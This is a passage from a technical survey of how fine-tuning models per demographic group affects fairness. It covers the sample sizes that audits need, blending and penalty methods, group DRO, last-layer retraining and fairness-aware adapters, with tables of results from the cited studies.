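That is about 645 people per group for a gain of 5 points and 16,100 for a gain of 1 point. The totals for all four groups are about 2,600 and 64,400. By this formula, 50,000 people would be enough for only one yes-or-no attribute at a gain of 1 point, not three.

With fewer people than this, no test can guarantee a score of 25% on all possible data, and even with more, a good test may not exist. A tolerance of 25% is also generous, since auditors usually want fewer mistakes.

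In another way, the formula is too pessimistic for tuned heads. In its worst case, exactly one of the two models is correct for each person. A head tuned from the shared weights usually makes the same prediction as the shared model for most people. If the models differ for a share *q* of people, the same derivation replaces ε² with ε²/*q*. The table applies this with *q* = 10%. Its last column is a rough calculation for an ordinary paired test of one group, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change.

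| Gain to detect | Minimum per group, models always differ | Minimum per group, models differ for 10% | Ordinary test of one group, models differ for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 645 | 65 | 250 |
| 2 points | 4,000 | 400 | 1,500 |
| 1 point | 16,100 | 1,600 | 6,200 |

The last column is probably the most useful for planning an audit. A developer can estimate *q* before collecting any outcomes by running both models on the group's inputs and counting how often their predictions differ.

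### A loss the bound calls untestable

Cornelis and colleagues applied their method to intensive-care patients in MIMIC-III, comparing neural networks that took age and race labels as inputs with networks that did not. One pair predicted whether a patient would stay longer than three days, and another predicted the length of the stay. Because the group labels were used as inputs, this was not per-group fine-tuning either.

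| Group | Test patients, first task | Gain, stay over three days (points) | Gain, length of stay (squared error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, 45 and over | 8,443 | +0.63 | +0.0021 |
| White, 18 to 45 | 1,146 | +0.44 | +0.0023 |
| Not white, 45 and over | 3,052 | −0.26 | +0.0108 |
| Not white, 18 to 45 | 696 | −2.16 | +0.0212 |
| All | 13,337 | +0.26 | +0.0051 |

The smallest group lost the most on the yes-or-no task and gained the most on the other task, although both concern the same hospital stays. Whether personalisation helps a group can therefore depend on how the developer frames the prediction. The squared errors are in standardised units, so the sizes of the changes can't be compared between the two columns.

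Cornelis and colleagues call the yes-or-no result untestable. They wanted to confirm that every group gained at least 0.2 points, but the lowest possible score for that test was above 40%, close to the 50% of a coin toss. By their formula, each of four equal groups would need about 402,000 patients to bring the score down to 25%.

The small group's loss may still be meaningful, because whether this one group lost is an easier question to answer. A loss of 2.16 points among 696 patients is 15 extra errors. If the two networks differed for 70 of these patients, a split that unfavourable would have about a 4% probability of occurring by chance. If they differed for 210, the probability would be about 15%. The published gains do not show how often the networks differed, so the loss could be real or noise.

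The regression result is also less certain than it looks. Cornelis and colleagues found no barrier to testing whether every group gained and concluded that every group did, but the smallest gain, 0.0021, barely exceeded their threshold of 0.002. Their formula for this case relies on a simplification that makes small gains look much easier to test. If the typical spread of individual gains were 0.1, the formula would require about 80 patients per group, while an exact calculation for the same distribution requires about 4,000. A confidence interval for each group's gain would have been more informative.

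Small datasets can rarely show whether each group is better off than with the shared model. Cornelis and colleagues calculated that one heart-disease test set could not be used to test for gains below 11.6 points, even with a 25% tolerance.

### When the test cannot decide

An inconclusive test usually means that the group's gain could plausibly be positive or negative. Reporting the range of plausible gains is more useful than writing "no significant difference". If the range is −6 to +3 points, a developer who tunes the model for that group accepts a real possibility of harming it. If the range is −0.5 to +0.5, tuning hardly matters for that group, and the attribute may not be worth collecting. Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend against collecting sensitive information, such as HIV status, in that case.

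The developer can get a clearer answer without recruiting more people by auditing fewer attributes, although merging groups can hide that some people are worse off, as with the young women in the constructed example. Cross-validation helps too. The developer can also compare the models' cross-entropy losses, which change with the predicted probability even when the prediction stays the same. However, a lower loss is only supporting evidence, because it can accompany worse decisions.

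If the answer is still unclear, the developer can do what Suriyakumar and colleagues propose and give each group whichever model works best for it, whether shared, personalised or separate. In the kidney audit, returning the two groups of men to the shared model would remove their losses without affecting anyone else. The researchers report that also allowing separate models would increase the overall gain by 6.2 points.

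The rule needs two safeguards. The lowest of three measured errors is partly due to luck, so the developer should choose the model on validation data and measure its gain on test data that played no part in the choice. The developer should also keep the shared model when the errors are nearly equal. Otherwise, a small group may switch models because of the results for two or three people.

Returning a group to the shared model guarantees rationality but not envy-freeness, because another group's head might still work better for it. The options for each group can therefore include other groups' heads. Women with little data of their own might do well with a head tuned on a larger group with similar habits, but each extra candidate makes it more likely that the chosen head scored best by chance.

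A developer can also keep collecting evidence after release. The app shows a small group the shared model's goals and records the goals that the tuned head would have set. Each day adds a paired comparison without showing anyone the untested head's goals. These comparisons show which model predicts activity better under the shared model's goals, but a trial would be needed to find out how people respond to the tuned head's goals.

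## Sharing data between groups instead of tuning each alone

When a group has too little data to train its own head, developers can train one on the group's examples together with examples from other groups. This reduces estimation error and still removes some of the mismatch between the shared model and the group. Developers have to choose whose data to use and how heavily to weight it, and a bad choice can still harm the group.

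### Blending the shared model with the group's own head

The simplest option is to average the two models' predictions. For the earlier group of 200 examples, the shared model had a mismatch of 0.1 and the group's own head had an estimation error of 0.325. If the head gets a weight of α and the shared model gets 1 − α, the expected error above noise is

α² × 0.325 + (1 − α)² × 0.1.

This ignores the shared model's own estimation error, which is small if there is plenty of data overall. The group's error is lowest, at 0.076, when α = 0.1/(0.1 + 0.325) = 0.235. The shared model alone leaves an error of 0.1, so a head that would have harmed the group if used alone now helps it.

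The best weight also equals *n*/(*n* + *n*₀), where *n*₀ is the break-even group size, here 650. Actuaries use a similar formula, called "credibility", to decide how much a customer's premium should depend on that customer's own claims. Blending helps most at the break-even size, where it halves the error of either model alone. With 2,000 examples, the best weight is 0.75, and the error falls only from 0.0325 to 0.0245 because the group's own head is already good.

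If the weight is too high, the error is higher than the shared model's. For the group of 200, this happens at any weight above 0.47. If the mismatch were 0.02 instead of 0.1, even a weight of 0.235 would raise the error from 0.02 to 0.03. Developers can use validation data to choose the weight, with zero as one of the options. But a small group has little validation data, so it may be safer to estimate one *n*₀ from all the small groups together, then calculate each group's weight from that and the group's size.

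Blending does not remove the base-rate problem. In the step-goal example, minority members with the activity signal had a probability of 64% under the shared model and 40% under their own head. Averaging the two heads' scores, with a weight of 0.235 on the group's own head, gives 59%, so these users keep their high goals. If that weight is above about 0.59, they all lose their high goals. A large group should have a weight near 1, so it would still need its own cut-off.

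### Penalising distance from the shared weights

Apparently nothing kept the tuned heads near the shared weights in the experiment by Yfantidou and colleagues. The smallest change that would do so is a penalty on a head's distance from those weights. Training then minimises

Σ loss + λ‖*w* − *w*₀‖²,

where the sum runs over the group's examples, *w*₀ is the shared weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With squared error and the uncorrelated features assumed earlier, each weight ends up at

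(*n* × own best fit + λ × shared value)/(*n* + λ).

With λ = 650 and *n* = 200, the group's own fit gets a weight of 200/850 = 0.235, the same as in the blend. The penalty acts like 650 extra examples that agree with the shared model.

When features vary by different amounts, the penalty can do better than a single blending weight. A feature that hardly varies within the group provides little evidence about its weight, so the penalty holds that weight closer to the shared value. For a feature with a variance of 0.1 instead of 1, the group's own fit counts for only 3% of the estimate.

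In a deep network there is no such simple formula, but the penalty can cover every layer. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary fine-tuning, and a very large λ returns the shared model. The penalty makes it less risky to unfreeze lower layers for a small group. FedProx, a federated-learning method described in *Enhancing Group Fairness in Federated Learning through Personalization* (Yang, Payani and Naghizadeh, 2024), uses a penalty of this kind. The penalty adds little computation, and whoever tunes the head needs the shared weights but not other groups' data, which is convenient if those data are private.

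Both methods work poorly when a group differs sharply from everyone else in one respect. For the users with a joint problem, 1,000 extra steps today predict 500 fewer tomorrow, but the shared model predicts 400 more. A blend with a weight of 0.235 on their own head predicts about 190 more, which is closer but still has the wrong sign. The weight would have to exceed 0.44 for the blend to predict a decrease.

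Knowing which weights differ between groups can reduce error more than any blend. If the whole mismatch of 0.1 came from one weight, and the developer tuned only that weight, the error with 200 examples would be 1/200 = 0.005 instead of 0.076. A developer who doesn't know which weight differs can penalise the sum of the absolute changes in the weights instead of the sum of the squared changes, which tends to change a few weights a lot and leave the rest unchanged.

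### Training on other groups' examples at a reduced weight

In *Decoupled Classifiers for Group-Fair and Efficient Machine Learning*, Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2018) train a classifier for each group on everyone's data, giving the group's own examples a weight of 1 and all others a weight θ between 0 and 1. At θ = 1 every group gets the same model, and at θ = 0 each group's model learns only from that group's data. Suppose a group has 200 examples and everyone else has 1,800. At θ = 0.1 the outside examples count as 180, so the group supplies 53% of the total weight, compared with 10% at θ = 1.

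How large θ should be depends on whether the groups agree about which classifiers are good. Dwork and colleagues measure disagreement by Δ, the most that one classifier's advantage over another can differ between groups. They derive a bound on the error, and θ = 0 gives the best bound once the group has at least

(2/Δ²) × log(2|*C*|/δ)

examples, where |*C*| is the number of candidate classifiers and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With 1,000 candidates and a δ of 5%, the threshold is about 2,100 examples for a Δ of 0.1 and 8,500 for a Δ of 0.05. Developers will rarely know Δ, so in their experiments the researchers chose θ for each group by cross-validation, from 0, 1 and fractions in between.

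They tested the method on about 47 public datasets with linear regression. They had no real sensitive attributes, so they used the first suitable yes-or-no feature in each dataset as a stand-in, such as the top-left square of a noughts-and-crosses board. The method lowered error on many datasets and raised it on far fewer. Borrowing was important to this result. Without it (θ fixed at 0), separate models did clearly worse on a number of datasets than one model that included the group label.

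This is decent evidence that sharing data between groups works better than training on each group separately, but weaker evidence that small groups benefit. Each group had at least 100 examples, and the published comparison averages the two groups' errors, so one group's error could have risen while the other's fell. In *Fairness without Harm*, Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019) interpret the same experiments as showing that this kind of sharing can still harm a group.

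A smaller test by Dwork and colleagues shows that a group's classifier can borrow other groups' examples of one outcome but not the other. They trained classifiers to recognise photographs of people in suits, with 462 men and only 44 women among the positive examples. The women's classifier learned from the 44 women in suits and all 1,295 photographs of men and women without suits. A single classifier for everyone ranked a woman in a tuxedo among the ten women most likely to be wearing suits. The women's classifier did not, perhaps because the single classifier had learned mostly what men's suits look like. Both approaches were 94.5% accurate, and the researchers call the example anecdotal.

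The method can also correct unequal selection rates. It trains several classifiers for each group, which differ in how many positive predictions they make, and picks the combination that minimises a joint loss. This loss can include both errors and a penalty for differences between groups.

If the penalty for unequal errors is too large, making predictions worse for one group can lower the loss without helping the other. Suppose the loss is 0.4 times the sum of two groups' errors plus 0.6 times the difference between them. Errors of 20% and 30% give a loss of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 10 = 26. Raising the better-served group's error to 30% lowers the loss to 0.4 × 60 = 24. Dwork and colleagues show that this cannot happen if the difference gets no more weight than the sum.

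### Splitting by attribute only where no group loses

A group can also pool all its data with the groups most like it. Ustun, Liu and Parkes search for a set of classifiers that meets the audit's two fair-use conditions, rationality and envy-freeness.

Their procedure begins with one classifier for everyone. In each round, it tries splitting each current group by each attribute not already used to form that group, trains a classifier on each part, and keeps the split that seems least likely to violate either condition. It can split some groups further than others, producing, for example, one classifier for young men, one for older men and one for all women.

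The procedure then tests each stage of the splitting on held-out people, using McNemar's test with a Bonferroni correction. It discards any stage at which a group does significantly worse than it would with the shared classifier or another group's. Developers choose among the remaining stages, for example by picking the one with the lowest error for its worst-performing group. The tests cover the finest groups, so young women and older women get separate checks even if they share a classifier.

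Ustun and colleagues trained the classifiers either with ordinary logistic regression or by searching for the linear classifier with the fewest errors. The table shows the number of violations on test data that were statistically significant at the 10% level.

| Task | Examples | Groups | Classifiers kept (fewest errors) | Largest gain for any group, points (fewest errors) | Violations (fewest errors) | Violations (logistic regression) | Violations (separate logistic regression for every group) |
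|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 49,440 | 12 | 9 | 10.0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sleep apnea | 3,016 | 6 | 2 | 30.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Arrest | 7,168 | 6 | 2 | 2.2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Lung cancer | 62,916 | 4 | 4 | 2.8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Violent crime | 10,960 | 6 | 6 | 14.4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The procedure had no violations on any dataset when it used the fewest-errors classifiers, but it had five in total when it used logistic regression, no fewer than training a separate logistic regression for every group. Careful splitting alone was therefore not enough to prevent violations. Logistic regression minimises cross-entropy rather than the number of errors, so a group's own model can make more errors than the shared one even on its training data. The fewest-errors search prevents this, but only on the training data.

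The apnea result shows how much the choice of split can matter. With two classifiers shared among six groups, one group gained 30.8 points, whereas with separate logistic regressions no group gained more than 13.7.

The procedure keeps a split unless the tests find a significant loss, so a small group could still lose accuracy unnoticed. It also sets aside a third of the training data for these checks. A mathematical guarantee would need far more data. For four groups, 1,000 candidate classifiers and measured gaps of 5 points, the paper's formula gives about 187,000 examples per group for 95% confidence.

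Developers need each user's attributes to train these classifiers and to choose which one to use for each person. Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025) remove that requirement in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*. They argue that demographic attributes may be a poor way to group people for a given task. Their method trains a network to sort people into a fixed number of groups based on their ordinary inputs, together with a classifier for each group. They report that it outperformed methods that had access to the sensitive attributes.

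The method's guarantees cover only the groups it forms, so women or people with diabetes, who are scattered across several of those groups, could still end up worse off. The training objective also rewards a classifier for being wrong about people outside its group, because they are then less likely to envy the group's members. With two groups, being wrong about an outsider is rewarded a third as much as being right about a member. Developers should therefore check each group's gain over the shared model separately from the envy score, which can improve without helping anyone when another group's classifier gets worse.

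### Borrowing from similar people

Recommender systems, which suggest films or products, have the same problem with people of unusual taste. *Fighting Mainstream Bias in Recommender Systems via Local Fine Tuning* (Zhu and Caverlee, 2022) divided users into fifths by how far their taste was from the majority's. On a film dataset, recommendations for the most mainstream fifth scored 0.48 on a 0-to-1 scale of ranking quality, compared with 0.21 for the least mainstream fifth.

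Their remedy, local fine-tuning, gives each user a model tuned on that user's neighbours:

1. Train a shared model, giving niche users more weight.
2. Describe each user by a mixture of 70% their own record and 30% the average record of similar users.
3. Treat everyone whose description is similar enough as a neighbour.
4. Fine-tune a copy of the shared model on the neighbours' data alone.

The mixture in the second step finds neighbours that comparing raw records would miss. If two people have each watched only one film, and the films are different silent comedies, their records have nothing in common. Mixing in similar users' records can show that their tastes are close.

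Across three datasets, ranking quality rose by an average of 13.8% for the three most niche fifths of users and 3.1% for the other two. On the film data, the extra weight in the first step produced about half of the gain for the most niche fifth but made recommendations slightly worse for the most mainstream one. Local fine-tuning then raised ranking quality for both groups above its original level.

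The similarity threshold for choosing neighbours mattered most to niche users and made little difference to mainstream users. If the threshold was too high, niche users had too few neighbours, and if it was too low, they learned from people unlike themselves.

Fine-tuning a model every time someone opens an app takes a lot of computation, so Zhu and Caverlee also tested a version that tunes 100 models in advance and averages their predictions, weighting each by its similarity to the user. On the film data, this version kept 94% of the gain for the fifth of users with the most niche tastes. The researchers chose the 100 models to span different tastes. Choosing them to cover as many users as possible, as an earlier method did, mostly produced models suited to mainstream users.

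*Countering Mainstream Bias via End-to-End Adaptive Local Learning* (Pan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the hand-picked neighbours with several networks trained together. Each user's prediction is a weighted average of the networks' outputs, with more weight on networks that have predicted that user's held-out choices well. The method needs no group labels or similarity threshold, but it needs some validation data from every user.

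The method also accounts for the model learning some users' preferences more slowly than others'. In ordinary training on the film data, recommendations were best for the most mainstream users after about 60 passes through the data, but for the most niche users only after nearly 300. After an initial period, the method therefore gives more weight to users whose loss is still falling.

This is compatible with the tendency of small groups to overfit sooner, because the situations are different. A network training on everyone's data tends to learn common patterns first and rare ones later, whereas a head training only on a small group's data soon runs out of real patterns to learn. Some of the benefit of tuning may therefore come just from extra training. A developer can check this by training the shared model for longer and seeing whether the minority's error falls as much as it did with tuning.

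The table gives ranking quality in the tests by Pan and colleagues.

| Dataset | Users | Shared model | Local fine-tuning | Adaptive local learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Most niche fifth | 0.235 | 0.271 | 0.275 |
| Films | Most mainstream fifth | 0.455 | 0.466 | 0.473 |
| Yelp reviews | Most niche fifth | 0.069 | 0.074 | 0.077 |
| Yelp reviews | Most mainstream fifth | 0.136 | 0.143 | 0.151 |
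| CDs and vinyl | Most niche fifth | 0.110 | 0.134 | 0.139 |
| CDs and vinyl | Most mainstream fifth | 0.160 | 0.177 | 0.201 |

Adaptive local learning performed best for both kinds of user on every dataset. But it left a wider gap between them than local fine-tuning did, and on two datasets the gap was also wider than with the shared model. A developer who wants nobody to lose would choose it, but might not if the goal were equal service.

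It is unclear how well either method would work for health data. In film recommendation, people with similar records have by definition liked similar films, and their taste is what the model has to predict. In health, the same step count can mean different things for two people, for example if one has a joint problem and will need to rest the next day. A model trained on neighbours with similar inputs would then learn the wrong pattern. Choosing neighbours by how their past days turned out would be safer, but a new user has no such history.

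### Clustering clients in federated learning

In federated learning, each client can train a model with a cluster of similar clients. Yang, Payani and Naghizadeh studied how this and other forms of personalisation affect fairness within each client. They treated the 50 US states and Puerto Rico as clients, each with 1,000 training examples from census data. They compared training each state alone, training one shared model, and five personalised methods: three kinds of clustering, a penalty for moving away from the shared model, and local fine-tuning. They measured fairness mainly by the gap in selection rates between two groups within a state, averaged over states.

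| Prediction and groups | Shared model, compared with each state alone | Personalised methods, compared with the shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, white and non-white people | Smaller gap | Smaller gap for local fine-tuning, larger for the other four |
| Employment, women and men | Smaller gap | Smaller gap for all five |
| Income, women and men | Larger gap | Slightly smaller gap for all five |

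The researchers conclude that personalisation can improve fairness as an unintended benefit, and they offer two explanations. One is the amount of data. Most states had few non-white people in work, so a model trained on only one state's data learned little about them, and sharing data between states helped. Clustering lost some of that advantage because each cluster had less data than the whole country. Local fine-tuning kept the advantage because it started from a model trained on every state.

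Their other explanation is that the same change sometimes improves both accuracy and fairness. Women's and men's employment data were similar within each state, so a model that fitted the state better also treated the two groups more equally. In the income data, fewer women than men had the positive outcome, and the shared model was more accurate than training alone but left a larger gap between the two groups.

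They also prove, for a simple case, that setting a cut-off with data from dissimilar clients can widen the gap in true positive rates between groups. Suppose scores for people with the positive outcome are normally distributed, with a mean of 7 in one group and 6 in the other, and a standard deviation of 1 in both. With a cut-off of 5, the true positive rates are 98% and 84%. If other clients' data raise the cut-off to 5.5, the rates fall to 93% and 69%, and the gap grows from 14 percentage points to 24.

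These results are consistent with the fitness-tracker study. Yang and colleagues personalised by state, so each model served both groups in each comparison. No model was trained only on data from non-white people or only on data from women, so none could just learn one group's base rate. Personalising by something other than the attribute of concern may therefore be safer, although the white and non-white comparison shows that it can still widen a gap.

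The benefit of clustering may also be somewhat overstated. The researchers rescaled the inputs of six states to make the clients more different, and one clustering method mainly separated those states from the rest.

They then built fairness into the clustering. In their algorithm Fair-FCA, each client repeatedly joins the cluster whose model has the lowest value of

γ × loss + (1 − γ) × fairness gap

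on the client's own data, and then helps to train that model. Suppose one cluster's model has a loss of 0.50 and a gap of 0.20 for a client, and another's has a loss of 0.55 and a gap of 0.05. At γ = 0.9 the scores are 0.47 and 0.50, so the client joins the more accurate cluster. At γ = 0.5 they are 0.35 and 0.30, so it joins the fairer one. In the census experiments, a γ of 0.5 reduced the gap in selection rates at some cost in accuracy, compared with the same clustering method without the fairness term.

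Fair-FCA needs group labels at every client, and the developer has to choose the number of clusters in advance. Fair-FCA changes which model a client trains and uses, but training within each cluster still minimises ordinary loss, so it can do little for a client if no cluster has a fair model. If a client has few minority members, its measured fairness gap is so imprecise that chance could decide which cluster it joins.

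### Adjusting one clinical model for each subgroup

Ngaha, Kenfack and colleagues (2025) share almost everything between groups in *Towards Personalized Healthcare Without Harm via Bias Modulation*. They first train a network to predict a patient's group attributes, such as race and gender, then use it to adjust a second network, which makes the diagnosis. "Bias" in the title means a number added inside a network, like the intercept *b* in a linear equation, not unfairness. They train the diagnostic network on everyone's data, so no model has to be trained on a small subgroup's data alone.

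The method improved performance for every subgroup in a heart-disease dataset, but for only two of the four in a mortality dataset. It produced larger gains and less harm than a separate model for each subgroup. The heart-disease result is encouraging, but Cornelis and colleagues found that such datasets can be too small to confirm such a result.

It is unclear why the other two mortality subgroups did not improve. If the added numbers shift only the final score, the method can correct a predicted risk that is too high or too low for a subgroup, but it can't account for a symptom that means something different for its members. Numbers added in earlier layers can change how the network responds to a symptom, but they require learning more from each subgroup's data. Training a separate model for those two subgroups and comparing it with the adjusted one would help distinguish these explanations.

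## Changing the training loss to protect small groups

A developer can change the training loss instead of sharing data between groups, for example by counting errors on a small group more heavily or by penalising differences between groups. This can help when the groups share weights, but it does little once each group has its own head.

### Why weighting does little for a separate head

Suppose a developer multiplies the loss on every example from a woman by five. The women's head then minimises 5*L* instead of *L*, where *L* is the women's average loss. The same weights minimise both, so a fully trained head comes out the same.

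Multiplying the loss can still change the result in two ways. In plain gradient descent, it makes each training step larger, so if training stops early, the head may end up farther from the shared weights. If training also penalises distance from the shared weights, multiplying the loss by five has the same effect as dividing the penalty by five. A developer who wants either effect can get it more simply by changing the number of steps or the penalty.

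How much each group counts in the loss matters when groups share parameters. In per-group fine-tuning, they do so in the shared stage, which produces the frozen features that every head uses. In the earlier example, late-evening bursts of steps predict a quiet day only for users with a joint problem. Suppose these users supply a tenth of the data and a feature for the bursts would lower their loss by 0.05. The feature would then lower the overall loss by only 0.005. If both groups counted equally, it would lower the overall loss by 0.025, so training would be more likely to create it.

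### Three losses for shared weights

Let *L*₉ be group *g*'s average loss, *n*₉ its number of examples and *N* the total. Ordinary training minimises Σ(*n*₉/*N*)*L*₉, so large groups dominate. There are three common alternatives:

- Weight each example by *N*/*n*₉, so that every group's average counts equally. Training then minimises Σ*L*₉.
- Minimise the largest *L*₉, which means always working on the group with the highest loss.
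- Keep the ordinary loss and add a penalty for differences, such as λ|*L*₁ − *L*₂|.

The earlier example of users with a joint problem shows how these differ. If a model predicts *w* thousand extra steps tomorrow for every 1,000 extra today, the best *w* is 0.5 for the majority and −0.5 for the minority, who make up a tenth of users. Let the squared errors be (*w* − 0.5)² + 0.2 for the majority and (*w* + 0.5)² + 0.6 for the minority, where 0.2 and 0.6 are the errors due to variation that no model can predict.

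| Training rule | Extra steps predicted per 1,000 extra today | Majority's loss | Minority's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | +400 | 0.21 | 1.41 |
| Penalty on the difference, λ = 0.3 | +100 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| Groups weighted equally | 0 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Worst group's loss | −200 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Separate weight for each group | +500 and −500 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

With a single weight, any change that helps the minority hurts the majority, and the rules differ only in how far they move the weight in the minority's favor. Equal weighting moves it only to zero because it doesn't account for how hard each group is to predict. Worst-group training moves it until the groups' losses are equal, and the penalty does the same once λ reaches 0.6.

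When each group has enough data to estimate its own weights, separate weights are better for both groups than any of these compromises. Changing the loss is therefore most useful for groups too small to have their own head, or for improving the features that the heads use.

### Worst-group training needs strong regularisation

The second alternative is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm that gives each group a weight, which grows while the group's loss is high, and scales each training step by the weight of the example's group. The method needs group labels during training but not afterwards.

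They tested it on three tasks in which a clue usually gives the right answer but sometimes misleads. The first was to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and only 56 of 4,795 training photos showed a waterbird on land. The second was to tell blond from dark hair, and only 1,387 of 162,770 photos showed blond men. The third was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each group combined an attribute with an outcome, such as "blond man", so the method also rebalanced outcomes among men. Unlike giving all men the same weight, this would change a head trained only on men.

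With standard settings, the networks fitted almost every training example, so every group's loss was close to zero and it hardly mattered which loss the researchers minimised. On new photos of faces, accuracy for the worst group was 41.1% with either ordinary training or group DRO. On the bird photos, however, group DRO raised the worst group's accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9%.

The researchers then increased regularisation until the networks could no longer fit all the training data. With ordinary training, a much stronger penalty on large weights lowered worst-group accuracy on the bird dataset from 60.0% to 21.3%, because the network fitted the common groups at the expense of the rare one. With group DRO and the same penalty, worst-group accuracy was 84.6%. Regularisation therefore helped the rare group only when combined with a loss that protected it. Stopping training early had a similar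 effect.

The table compares the methods after the researchers had tuned the settings for each.

| Task | Average accuracy: ordinary | Average: inverse-size weights | Average: group DRO | Worst group: ordinary | Worst group: inverse-size weights | Worst group: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
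| Sentence pairs | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Weighting groups by the inverse of their size did nearly as well on the photos. It made results worse on the sentence pairs, where it seems to have overemphasised the rare group at the expense of others, so a group's size is only a rough guide to whether it needs help.

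In a simple model like the step example, some set of fixed weights on the groups' average losses always gives the same answer as worst-group training. In the step example, weights of 0.7 for the minority and 0.3 for the majority give that answer. Sagawa and colleagues show that such weights may not exist for a neural network.

They also tried adding *C*/√*n* to the loss of each group with *n* training examples, because small groups overfit more. This raised worst-group accuracy on the birds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered the average from 96.6% to 93.7%. When *C* was too large, small groups improved at the expense of large ones.

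### Retraining one last layer for everyone

Fairness penalties can overfit too. In *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023) used the same celebrity photos. They compared true positive rates and false positive rates between men and women, and took the larger of the two gaps as their measure. When they trained a whole network with a penalty on such gaps, the gap was zero on the training photos and 49.9 points on the test photos.

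Their remedy is to train a network normally, freeze everything below the last layer, and train a new last layer on balanced data with the penalty. The balanced set had 1,569 photos for each combination of gender and hair colour. The same new layer was used for women and men, so this is not per-group tuning. The table gives test results averaged over twenty runs.

| Method | Weighted accuracy | Gap between men and women, points |
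|---|---|---|
| Whole network, with penalty | 91.4% | 49.9 |
| Last layer, unbalanced data | 91.3% | 32.7 |
| Last layer, balanced data | 90.8% | 20.7 |
| Last layer, unbalanced data with penalty | 90.1% | 15.3 |
| Last layer, balanced data with penalty | 89.2% | 10.7 |

Balancing and the penalty each narrowed the gap, and together they narrowed it most. When the researchers minimised the worst group's loss instead, accuracy for the worst combination of gender and hair colour was 39.3% with the whole network and 80.3% with a balanced last layer. The researchers don't report accuracy for the better-served combinations, but weighted accuracy fell from 91.0% to 89.8%, which suggests that accuracy fell for some of them.

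The gains were smaller on UTKFace, a collection of face photos with less extreme imbalances. The task was to distinguish people aged 35 or under from older people. The gap fell from 14.1 to 2.6 points, and weighted accuracy fell from 80.4% to 78.1%. With the worst-group loss, the worst combination's accuracy rose only from 71.0% to 74.5%.

Mao and colleagues ran a side experiment that is relevant to where a developer should intervene. A network trained on the unbalanced photos correctly classified only 26.8% of the worst combination. They retrained its last layer on 428 balanced images that showed only hair, and its worst-combination accuracy on other hair-only images was 86.3%. A network trained on balanced photos from the start reached 82.7%. The first network had evidently learned useful features for blond men, but its last layer used them poorly.

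The comparison is slightly unfair to balanced training, which probably had far fewer photos to learn from. The frozen features were also not ideal, since retraining an early block of layers gave a worst-combination accuracy of 86.0%, compared with 78.1% for retraining the last one. A developer of a step-goal model could run the same kind of test by fitting a new head on balanced data. If error for the minority group stays high, the features are a likely cause, and it may be worth changing the loss in the shared stage.

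### Penalising uneven losses in an adapter

Sukumaran, Romero-Soriano and colleagues (2024), in *FairLoRA*, add a penalty to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the adapter method described earlier. Training minimises

*L* + λ Σ(*L*₉ − *L̄*)²,

where *L̄* is the average of the groups' losses. If two groups have losses of 0.2 and 0.6, the penalty is λ × (0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.08λ. Because it squares the differences, it acts mainly on large gaps.

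In the experiments, the "groups" in the penalty were classes of object to recognise, not groups of people. They compared ordinary LoRA with FairLoRA on three pre-trained networks, using GeoDE, a set of photos of 40 kinds of everyday object from six world regions. Performance was measured by F1, which combines the share of a class's objects that the model finds with how often it is right when it names that class. For the worst class, F1 rose from 87.2 to 88.9 with CLIP, from 87.0 to 87.7 with DINO and from 86.8 to 87.1 with ViT. For the best class, it barely changed, rising 0.1 points with CLIP and 0.3 with ViT and falling about 0.3 with DINO.

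On the bird photos, the worst class gained 0.7 points with CLIP, lost 0.1 with DINO and lost 1.6 with ViT. The gap in true positive rates between birds on land and birds on water, which is more like a gap between groups, shrank from 43.9 to 37.8 points with CLIP and changed little with the other two models. Each figure averages only three runs, and many of the changes are no larger than the variation between runs. The penalty may help, but these results are weak evidence that it would help a small group of users.

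A small group would also pose a practical problem because the method calculates the penalty within each small batch of training examples. A group that supplies 2% of the data would be missing from about half of all batches of 32, so a developer would need to sample the batches by group.

All these losses require group labels, which the developer may not be allowed to see. Kamalaruban and Burrell (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints*, let an auditor hold the labels and work with the developer without sharing them. One of their losses, orthogonality loss, consistently reduced bias without making the model less useful. A second, adversarial training, helped in some cases, and a third showed no clear benefit.

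### Tuning the weights most responsible for a gap

*SWiFT* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets how much each weight changes, rather than choosing which layers to tune. It estimates how strongly each weight affects the gap between groups and prediction, and divides the first estimate by the second. The tanh function turns this ratio into a number between 0 and 1, which multiplies the weight's updates. A weight with a ratio of 0.1 gets about 10% of its normal update, and one with a ratio of 2 gets about 96%.

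The method first tunes the layers below the head, mainly to reduce the gap. It then zeroes the head weights most related to the gap and retrains the head, mainly to predict well. The data for this stage are balanced between groups and amount to at most a quarter of the original training set.

Yan and colleagues trained networks to detect melanoma in skin images and collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, then tested them on images from other collections. They compared their method with the original network and eight other ways of correcting it, including the last-layer method of Mao and colleagues. The table shows results for one of their networks, where "gap" means the difference in error rates between the two groups.

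| Test images and groups | Ranking score: original | Last layer | SWiFT | Gap: original | Last layer | SWiFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick-17k, light and dark skin | 0.586 | 0.571 | 0.668 | 0.159 | 0.113 | 0.096 |
| DDI, light and dark skin | 0.601 | 0.590 | 0.625 | 0.113 | 0.088 | 0.064 |
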